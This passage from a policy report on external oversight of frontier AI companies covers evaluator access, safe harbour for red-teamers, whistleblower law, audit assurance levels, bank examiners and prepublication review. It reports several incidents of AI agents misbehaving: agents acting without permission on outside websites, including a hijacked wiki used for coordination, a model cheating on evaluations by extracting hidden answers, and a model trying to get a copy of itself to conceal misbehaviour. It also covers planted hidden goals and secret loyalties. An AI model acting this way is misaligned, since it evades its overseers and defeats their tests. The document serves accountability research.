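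Nightingale published its data along with its report, and Willison converted the data into a 68-megabyte database that anyone could search. According to the data, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May, and on 24 May they began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, which had been dormant. But in the chronology OpenAI gave at Black Hat, agents in its experimental run first got indirect access to the web on 26 May, after both sets of edits began. Either agents with some other route online made the edits, or OpenAI's chronology is incomplete. Outsiders can find this discrepancy, but they would need OpenAI's logs to resolve it.

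OpenAI objected to the word "hacking" and complained that it had not reviewed the report before publication. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of the incident. But it acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about this for weeks. By 9 September, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Nightingale had identified several more sites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had acted without permission. Later reports concerned an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. Sam Altman said of the disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

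This case strongly supports observing from outside. Two people with no special access made public something the company had not disclosed, and their first report led other researchers to search for similar traces. It also shows the limits of this approach. The investigators could see what the agents had written, but they had to infer whose agents they were until OpenAI confirmed it. They could not tell what task each agent had been given or whether anyone at the company had noticed.

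### Terms of service and safe harbour

Researchers who test a model's safeguards often break the company's terms of service, which usually forbid bypassing them. The company can close their accounts without a hearing. In the United States, they may also fear a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

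Account bans are the more common problem. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen during this work, along with his replacement accounts. A month earlier the news site 404 Media had found that ChatGPT now answered requests to repeat a word forever with a warning that they might violate its terms. Such requests had exposed private data, so OpenAI had good reason to block them, but the warning also made it riskier to check whether the fix worked.

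*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes a remedy with legal and technical protections. A company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for that research. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

To keep out people with bad intentions who call themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues would protect only those who obey the disclosure rules. They add that companies could let a trusted body such as a university approve researchers in advance, with an appeal for anyone whose account is closed. Several companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but a company that picks its own testers can favour those it expects to be gentle.

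The law has changed only a little. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue, however, and much AI testing looks for bias or dangerous advice rather than security holes. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from section 1201 for research on generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms and control of accounts, which an exemption would not change. Most of the problem is therefore left for the companies to solve.

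*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Software companies have long had a routine for this, in which a researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the flaw is then made public. The paper proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. It proposes the shared system because a prompt that defeats one company's AI model often defeats others too.

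In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only where a company adopts it. The 2024 proposal has the same limit, because it asks companies for promises and gives researchers no rights of their own. Neither helps anyone test a model that isn't on sale.

### The OpenAI firings

Outsiders depend heavily on what employees tell them about internal models and practices. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute partly about such conversations.

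The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

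Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on it, and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it.

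OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company said publicly on 9 October that an investigation had established that they breached clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details of any violation.

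The researchers had posted an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies the day before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that the leak damaged their efforts to limit such designs. They also write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

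Their individual accounts differ. Korbak says that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, that it concerned communication with METR, and that nobody specified what Korbak had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni says that someone from the company complained on the exit call about too much talk with outside safety organisations. In Balesni's defence, the letter states that Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

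An executive gave Wang access to an email inbox for recruiting. When the work was over, Wang asked the IT department to remove the access, but it didn't. Messages from that inbox appeared together with Wang's own, and Wang opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that all three fired employees had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

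Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has the evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. The accounts also overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak and Balesni could have followed their teams' working habits and still broken a written policy, particularly if managers had tolerated those habits. Wang admits opening the email but calls it an accident that the company's own IT failure made possible. OpenAI may know of other violations. If so, it could describe them in general terms without revealing anything secret, and its silence weakens its case.

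The letter contains three requests to OpenAI: keep the promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and let safety staff work openly with outside groups under clear rules. OpenAI said it agreed with these requests. The researchers feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow outsiders' access. The first fear proved wrong within six weeks, when OpenAI named METR among its four assessors. The second has some support, since the November terms fell well short of employee-like access, but nothing published connects those terms to the firings.

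The effect on remaining staff could be serious whatever the cause. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with an evaluator might count as a leak has good reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks before, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was on a safety team, and the other, Pavel Izmailov, had spent time on one.

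### Whistleblower protection

The law gives AI employees less protection than they might expect. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Protection for private employees usually depends on reporting a particular kind of wrongdoing, so an employee who reports a dangerous but legal model may not be protected.

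| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | Among other things, a "substantial and specific" danger to the public |
| Most state laws | Employees, including private ones | Violations of law; New York's goes further |
| California's SB 53 | Certain staff of frontier AI developers | Safety risks above a "catastrophic" threshold: more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
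| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill, May 2025) | AI employees | Violations of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Amendment to the annual US defence bill (proposed June 2026) | AI employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the AI bill |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI bill and proposed the amendment with Senator Chris Coons. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee from dismissal if that person had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They favour the AI bill because it would cover such a warning and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

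Companies can put pressure on insiders without firing them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired the executive for discriminating against a colleague, which the executive denies. Retaliation is very hard to prove in such a case.

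Better whistleblower law might still not have helped Korbak. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators. Explaining a log file to METR during an investigation that OpenAI had invited is also different from reporting a danger to the government. Employees who help evaluators would need protection written for that purpose, or at least a clear company rule on what they may discuss. The defence amendment would extend protection to contractors, which might cover some embedded evaluators, depending on whom their contracts are with.

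### The outsider's risk and the outsider's view

Outsiders carry much of the risk in both settings. An embedded reporter's unit knew where the reporter was, and OpenAI has approved its assessors' work in advance. The unilateral reporter on the Basra road and the researcher whose account was closed had no such arrangement. Insiders who talk to outsiders also take a risk, though their conversations may be authorised.

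But outside evaluators of AI companies face much less serious dangers than unilaterals did in Iraq. They risk a lawsuit, a lost account, a lost job and perhaps a career in an industry with few employers. Companies could remove many of these risks by changing their terms and promising not to sue. The Pentagon could have told a tank crew which building was full of journalists before the crew shelled it, but it could not have made Iraq safe for unilaterals by changing its policies.

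The comparison is even weaker on what outsiders can see. A unilateral reporter could reach the same street as an embed, sometimes on the same day, but an outside evaluator has no similar access to a company's internal systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need to explain an agent's behaviour: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. It recommends that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request, because usually only the developers have it.

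Nightingale could study DSEWiki, one of the two message boards of 2026, from outside because agents had written on pages that anyone could open. The other board consisted of agents' notes on Artifactory, inside OpenAI, where no search of the public web would have found them. To study the Hugging Face attack, three people had to work on OpenAI's premises, and they concentrated on a single week, 7 to 13 July, as they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

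## The case for inspectors with a legal right of entry

No law required OpenAI to let METR's investigators in. Some people conclude that neither invited guests nor outsiders are enough, and that at least some observers need access the company cannot refuse.

Four days after Amodei's essay, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put this view to the Senate in a joint letter with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others (ARI, 2026). The groups welcomed the companies' pledges but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted Congress to require independent audits.

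No reporter in 2003 had a legal right to join a unit, so the invasion of Iraq offers no evidence on how an observer with such a right would have done. There is some evidence from banking, where American examiners have worked inside the largest banks for decades.

### Leicht's standing presence

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that AI companies move quickly and that officials who learn of a danger late will have only crude choices, such as shutting a developer down or doing nothing. He wants the US government to secure access for third-party evaluators so that it has better options.

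After an incident, the White House could send a team of evaluators into the company to report on what happened and what should change. Between incidents, a few evaluators from an outside organisation would always be at the company. They would sit in the cafeteria, follow the company's Slack messages, look through logs and ask executives for meetings, and they could contact federal agencies directly. Leicht wants evaluators to watch the company and not just its models, because some of the riskiest decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before there is a product to test.

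Leicht doesn't want civil servants to be the embedded observers. The government lacks the expertise, and several departments are fighting over AI policy, so a team built inside the losing department could be sidelined. Safety researchers already know and trust the outside evaluators, but if security officials joined a Slack channel, "the channel would go quiet". Leicht also thinks that posting officials inside private companies is too intrusive, and compares it to what the Chinese Communist Party does.

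Parts of this are open to challenge. Leicht writes that almost everyone likes the evaluators, but Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long warned about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers. With so few, it says, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

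The bigger difficulty is that Leicht's evaluators would have no legal right of entry at first. Leicht expects no law soon, so the White House would telephone the companies and say what it wanted. They would probably comply, since OpenAI and Anthropic would not want to risk their planned stock market listings by suing. Leicht admits that this way of governing is "not precisely constitutional" and would prefer legislation. Formal agreements, government contracts or an industry standards body could come next, and eventually a law. Until a law passed, the evaluators would rely on political backing, which an administration could easily withdraw.

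Leicht also accepts that evaluators who get on well with a company may go easy on it. A government mandate should help, because evaluators would no longer need to please the company to be invited back. They could still make friends there, so Leicht suggests rotating them and having the government oversee them. That oversight would require some of the expertise the government now lacks.

### Four levels of assurance

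An inspector can establish only what their access and time allow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment; staff ignoring written policy |
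| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools themselves; collusion |
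| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

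The November pilots are modest on this scale. Transluce's six-week pilot with a handful of OpenAI's models looks like AAL-1. Apollo Research's four-month pilot is long enough for AAL-2, if OpenAI gives it enough access.

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is the important one for a right of entry. Auditors at the lower two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they drop that assumption and need the authority to look anywhere. A company could grant that authority by contract, but it could also end the contract when an auditor asked for a file it didn't want to share, so the auditor would struggle to rule out concealment.

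Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government officials, under a supervisory body whose standards the government approves. They hope that insurers and government purchasing rules will push companies to take part. If a company refuses access without good reason, they say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This gives an auditor some power without a law, if the auditor can publish the refusal and somebody acts on it. They call government involvement in the audit itself likely necessary only for AAL-4. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably carry out such audits, though the paper proposes strict independence rules for auditors.

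Some experimental evidence supports giving auditors deep access. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams succeeded only if they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only query the model failed, and most outside auditors have only that level of access.

### Access levels for the EU code

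The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

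At Access Level 1, evaluators can query the model and read its written reasoning, but they can't look inside the model itself. They also get checkpoints and a version trained without the usual refusals, and they can switch off safety filters. The company gives them basic information, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards.

Access Level 2 adds partial access to the model's workings. Evaluators can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. They can also retrain it on their own data, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The company also explains in detail how it ran its own tests.

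Access Level 3 would give evaluators complete access to the model, including the internal calculations behind each answer, along with the company's full test reports and a detailed account of its training data. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried this on a model whose weights a company keeps private.

The paper matches these levels to three phrases in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This matching is the researchers' interpretation, and they say the code leaves room for disagreement. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the code, had a week or less.

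Even Access Level 3 mostly concerns the model, whereas Brundage and colleagues want audits of the whole company. To find something like the agents' notes on OpenAI's Artifactory server, inspectors would need a right to examine a company's systems as well as its models, and to question its staff.

### What was binding in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it |
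| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories give external evaluators "appropriate" access |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers publish safety plans and describe their use of outside evaluators |
| White House Accord | Promise | Each company hires an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act, FRONTIER Act | Bills | Independent verification organisations check developers |

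The nearest thing to a right of entry is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to judge its compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026. But Article 92 does not provide for a standing presence at the company. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

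SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to admit any. Leicht counts California among a few states that have also adopted a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI developers with a state's approval. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California wanted mandatory audits and that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

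The White House Accord sets deadlines but has no legal force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the terms that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with officials on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and all six will announce how they plan to introduce internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

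Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". That was deliberate, since at the September launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An auditor that a company hires enters by invitation rather than by legal right, even if the White House set the deadline.

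The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

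The draft has one Republican sponsor. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The rival MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the checking to independent verification organisations.

A legal power also needs staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If the agency couldn't keep up, models could be released without evaluation.

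### Examiners inside the banks

US law lets federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies have worked on site year-round. The bank can't refuse them or choose who comes, so the examiners have by law the access that Leicht wants for AI evaluators.

Examiners were inside Citigroup and other large banks before the 2008 financial crisis but did not prevent it. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim interviewed New York Fed staff and found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following up. They were also afraid to contradict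 their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee described seeing "capture" (a regulator's drift towards the interests of the firms it regulates) within three weeks of starting work. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011, during the hiring of specialists that followed, and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance, and says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of them public in September 2014.

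Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman considered legal but "shady". After a meeting with Goldman about the deal, a Fed employee worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The examiners had a legal right to the information, but they still had reason to want Goldman to volunteer it, because examiners can demand a document only if they know to ask for it.

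The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not because she had raised concerns about any institution. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A federal judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on protects people who report breaches of laws or regulations, and the Fed's guidance was neither. An appeals court agreed the next year. Neither court decided why the Fed had dismissed her.

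Segarra's recordings cover one examiner's seven months at one bank, and they are better evidence of how her colleagues talked than of why she lost her job. Beim's review is broader and harder to dismiss, since the New York Fed commissioned it. Together they suggest that a legal right of entry doesn't stop examiners from deferring to the banks they supervise.

The examiners may still make a difference. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got extra attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, and their comparison covers supervision in general, not just examiners who work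 inside the bank. Still, it is the best available sign that observers whom a host can't refuse change what the host does.

The bank model does little to inform the public, because examiners' findings are confidential by law and the bank may not publish them either. People outside heard about the Santander meeting only because Segarra recorded it. Bank examiners can't be turned away, so their access is more secure than that of the embedded reporters of 2003, who could be expelled from a unit but published almost every day. Government evaluators at AI companies could also have secure access but publish nothing, unless the law required them to report publicly.

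### When the government is a customer

The government has its own interests in AI. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, note that federal agencies use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for everyday work. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers worth up to $200 million each. The executive branch also licenses exports of the chips developers depend on, and it can sue companies under competition law.

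Dillingham and colleagues are most worried about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model favour a particular person or group. Government testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the officials they work for. A developer hoping for a contract or a quick approval might make its model favour the administration without being asked.

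They cite no case in which this has happened. Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court called that pressure unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was constitutional.

The same conflict could affect inspections more generally. An inspector whose department relies on a company's model may hesitate to report that it is unsafe, and an administration that dislikes a company could use inspections to punish it. Leicht's telephone calls look especially vulnerable because they would leave so much to a few officials' discretion. The SAFE AI Act would at least set standards in law, but the Commerce Department would both judge the models and control chip exports. Banking had a similar problem in October 2008, when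 the Treasury bought shares in Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and other banks while federal examiners were working inside them.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science until 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. This would remove the executive branch's control over the findings. But the proposal covers only models already in use, so under it the team could not examine a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

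## Review before publication

The American rules for embedded reporters in 2003 set up no general review of their stories. Many people believe the military read the stories and cut what it disliked. The mistake is understandable, because officers had reviewed the press pools' copy in the Gulf War of 1991, and British forces in the 2003 invasion did require reporters to submit their work. OpenAI's embedded assessors must also show the company their reports before publishing them, so in this respect they have less freedom than American embeds had.

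### Security at the source

The Department of Defense wrote in its guidance of February 2003 that "there is no general review process for media products." It relied instead on "security at the source", which made soldiers responsible for keeping their own secrets. A commander who expected a reporter to see something sensitive, such as preparations for a battle, had to explain beforehand what the reporter could not publish. If a reporter saw it by accident, the commander had to explain afterwards. Reporters who were unsure were supposed to ask. Normally, no officer read their stories before they sent them.

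Prior review would have been hard anyway, because embeds produced thousands of stories a week and some broadcast live. Walter Rodgers of CNN talked to viewers for hours from a moving column of the 7th Cavalry, which no censor could have reviewed in advance. But a commander who can't review a story before it is published has more reason to keep the reporter away from the subject.

The department allowed an exception in which a commander could offer a reporter access to especially sensitive material in exchange for a security review of the resulting story. Agreement was "strictly voluntary", although a reporter who refused might not get access. The reviewer could look only for sensitive or classified information and could not make editorial changes. If the reviewer found such information, the military would ask the reporter to remove it or hold the story until the information was no longer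 sensitive. Commanders still had no authority to show reporters classified material.

This exception came with a condition that favoured the host, since a commander could offer the exchange only if coverage was "in the best interests of the DoD". A reporter looking into a bungled raid would probably not have received the offer. So the reviewer had to ignore whether a story was embarrassing, but the commander could consider it when deciding which stories to help with.

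A reporter who disagreed with a reviewer could appeal up the chain of command or to the Pentagon's public affairs office, which had the final say in disputes about embedding. Officers could not confiscate the story in the meantime. If a reporter refused to remove information that the military believed was classified, public affairs staff had to raise the matter with the reporter's employer. The Pentagon told officers to ask "why not release" instead of "why release", and to decide in minutes if possible.

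Commanders could impose embargoes, but only to protect operations, and they had to lift them as soon as the danger had passed. Some embargoes ended after a particular event or a fixed time. Embeds could not broadcast live from an airfield until the first strike aircraft had returned safely or the commander had agreed. They had to protect a wounded or dead soldier's identity for 72 hours or until the family had been told, whichever came first. Reporters could tell when these embargoes should end, so it was hard for an officer to extend one quietly.

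The department also wrote that the ground rules were "in no way intended to prevent release of" embarrassing or negative information. An editor could quote this sentence to an officer who objected to a story. But the office that ran the programme would also hear the final appeal, so the department would be deciding a dispute in which it had a stake.

### Embarrassing stories in practice

William Branigin of the *Washington Post* was embedded with the 3rd Infantry Division on 31 March 2003, when its soldiers fired on a vehicle full of civilians at a checkpoint near Najaf. US Central Command said that the soldiers had fired warning shots and that seven people had died. In the next day's *Post*, Branigin reported that ten had died and that a captain had shouted at a platoon leader that he had killed a family by not firing a warning shot soon enough. A week earlier, embeds had reported within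 hours that an American sergeant had attacked his own officers with grenades at a camp in Kuwait.

These two stories show that embeds could publish very damaging news quickly, but not how often reporters held such news back to stay on good terms with a unit, because unwritten stories leave no record.

The military could also delay stories without reading them. Under the guidance, commanders could temporarily restrict electronic transmissions for security reasons. During the invasion they told embeds to stop using phones on the Thuraya satellite network, because they feared Iraqi forces could locate troops from the signals. A reporter with no other phone had to borrow one or wait. The restriction applied to good and bad news alike, so it was poorly suited to suppressing a particular story. But a story could still lose its news value if it was delayed by a day.

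### The British Green Book

Britain's rules came out of the Falklands War of 1982. The reporters who covered the landings had sailed with the fleet and depended on the military to send their work home. Officials checked copy on the ships, and the Ministry of Defence often checked it again in London. Some television film took about three weeks to reach Britain. After complaints from the press and an inquiry by Parliament's defence committee, the ministry worked out arrangements with editors and broadcasters that became known as the Green Book.

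Under the Green Book, correspondents who accompanied British forces agreed to submit written stories, recorded broadcasts, film and photographs for security checking before sending them. British embeds therefore routinely needed an officer's clearance, which American embeds needed only after accepting a special bargain.

British officers checked stories for security and were not supposed to cut one because it made the army look bad. But a single fact can be both embarrassing and useful to an enemy. If a regiment has run short of ammunition, its commander has a military reason to keep this quiet, but so does the minister who failed to supply it, for political reasons. Nobody reading the story could tell which kind of reason had led to a cut.

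In 2003, officers seem to have reviewed copy more strictly in some units than in others. Review also suited newspapers better than live television, because an officer could discuss a live report with the correspondent beforehand but could not check the exact words.

Reporters who have to accept cuts can tell their audience about them. Brian Hanrahan of the BBC did this in the Falklands, when the rules kept him from saying how many British aircraft had joined a raid. He told viewers that he couldn't give the number, and added, "I counted them all out, and I counted them all back," so they still learned the important fact that every aircraft had returned. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, its journalists should say, where relevant, when someone has censored or monitored their reports.

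### METR's approval note

OpenAI's outside testers worked under tighter rules than the journalists embedded with either army. According to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks.

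In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence at the top. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Protecting trade secrets could plausibly explain the legal review, but it is harder to explain the communications review that way, since communications staff usually protect a company's reputation.

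In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about risk. It said that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, or led to any other changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

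The published report was unflattering. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the many tasks on which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counted these as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it counted them as successes, the figure rose above 270 hours, too high for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It also disclosed that OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

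OpenAI's reviewers let all of this through, which supports METR's account of the understanding. METR also called it reassuring that the company had caught and shared such incidents. Readers have no particular reason to doubt METR's sincerity here, but they have only METR's word that the review did not change the conclusions. The public also sees only the reports OpenAI approves, so even after reading several frank ones, it could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked another.

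### The terms of the November pilots

The November agreements make some of this understanding explicit. Transluce has editorial control over its report but must send OpenAI a copy before release. OpenAI can then request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is much broader than trade secrets, because nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, and access to that information is the reason for embedding one. Transluce acknowledges that redactions could limit the evidence it can give for its claims.

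The clause in Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is narrower. OpenAI may request cuts to confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This resembles the Pentagon's promise about embarrassing news, and it has the same weakness as the British security check. An unfavourable finding from inside a company will usually rest on confidential material, so OpenAI could nearly always give an acceptable reason for a redaction. The clause would still let Apollo object if OpenAI asked it to drop a conclusion that revealed no secret, and OpenAI would have to defend the request on other grounds.

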